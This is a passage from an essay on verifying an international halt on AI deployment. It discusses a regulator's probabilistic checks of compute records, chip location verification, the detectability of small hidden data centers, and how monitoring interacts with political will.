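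All 30 match, but the regulator estimates a 30% chance that a cheater would have kept the work out of the records. The probability of cheating therefore falls from 20% to about 8%. The regulator then compares the provider's figures for busy chip-hours with the work in the firm's records. If this comparison would catch 80% of the cheaters who leave work out, and the figures agree, the probability falls to about 2%.

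**The claim is probably true**, and the regulator can accept it while repeating the checks occasionally. This verdict is firmer than in the state's case because the provider, the bank and the employees don't work for the suspect. But it covers only the listed contracts, and it is weaker for a 100-agent unit, which would use about one chip in a thousand at a site this size, so 30 checks would probably miss it.

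An unlisted contract would change the verdict most. If an honest firm would forget to list one 5% of the time and a cheating firm would hide one 60% of the time, finding one raises the probability of cheating from 2% to about 21%. The regulator should then sample outputs from that site before accusing anyone. A mismatch that a second machine reproduces would be much more serious.

The regulator might also want to know whether the chips are where the firm says they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted server can send a signal to a chip and measure how long the reply takes. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. This could show that the chips haven't left the region, but not which model they run, so it belongs near the end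 of the list.

### Can verification ever be good enough?

Aaron Scher argues that large secret AI projects would be hard to hide if governments were determined to find them, and that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than physical impossibility. Leaders who believed that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone would spend billions on better checks and accept very invasive inspections. They might threaten to destroy the data centers of a country that refused inspection.

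Others share this optimism. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* says that if inspectors could work on site and question staff, a secret training run would be as hard to miss as a plane taking off in view of air traffic control. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the US and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

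The argument is fairly convincing for large projects, but the remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 300,000, which is enough inference compute for 2 million agents. The estimate is also shaky, since *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Scher's own paper is much less optimistic about small sites. It calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge, notes that inference needs relatively few chips, and describes computing capacity of around 8 H100s as effectively undetectable. Political will can bring more inspectors and harsher penalties, but the penalties don't make a 50 kW site easier to find. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the penalty must be more than fifty times the gain to deter cheating, and a penalty that large would make a false accusation disastrous.

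Efforts to improve verification may destroy political will. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, because the tools that detect cheating also reveal secrets, such as how reliable a country's computers are or how fast a laboratory works. The inspected side fears spying and releases less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of spying.

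In Daley's example, the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not technical calculations. The treaty that followed didn't cover underground tests, which needed inspections most.

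Daley, who has declared training runs in mind, wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what they collected. Recomputing outputs on an isolated machine at a declared data center comes close to this. Small hidden deployments make it considerably harder, because inspectors have to search ordinary buildings. To find a 2 MW load, a foreign inspector would need electricity records from perhaps a thousand factories, which would also show when each one was busy or idle.

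Opponents of an agreement can also keep demanding proof that not even four hidden machines exist, which nobody can provide. Daley writes that "We will not prove the negative" and suggests aiming to detect consequential cheating early enough to respond. For a deployment halt, the parties would have to agree beforehand on a size and a deadline, for example a good chance of finding 10,000 agents within a year. Late discovery is less of a problem for deployment than for training. A training run that inspectors discover too late has already produced the model, but shutting down a hidden deployment after a year still prevents the second year's work.

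The remaining doubt can itself do damage if governments assume the worst. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) draw on experience with nuclear weapons and argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. They observe that the more a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to set aside the worst scenarios. Like Scher, they see politics as the main obstacle, at least in the history of nuclear verification.

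Finding no sign of a small hidden deployment is only weak evidence that none exists, so governments may assume the worst. A government that suspects its rival has kept 100 agents running would do better to estimate how much harm they could do and prepare for that, for instance by fixing the flaws in its own software that those agents would look for. If it restarted its own agents instead, it would end the halt without any evidence of cheating. Preparing sacrifices less than abandoning the agreement and is useful even if the rival is honest. It offers less protection if the halted model is so capable that a few copies could do enormous damage. A 20% chance of that would justify very intrusive searches, and perhaps a refusal to rely on the halt at all.
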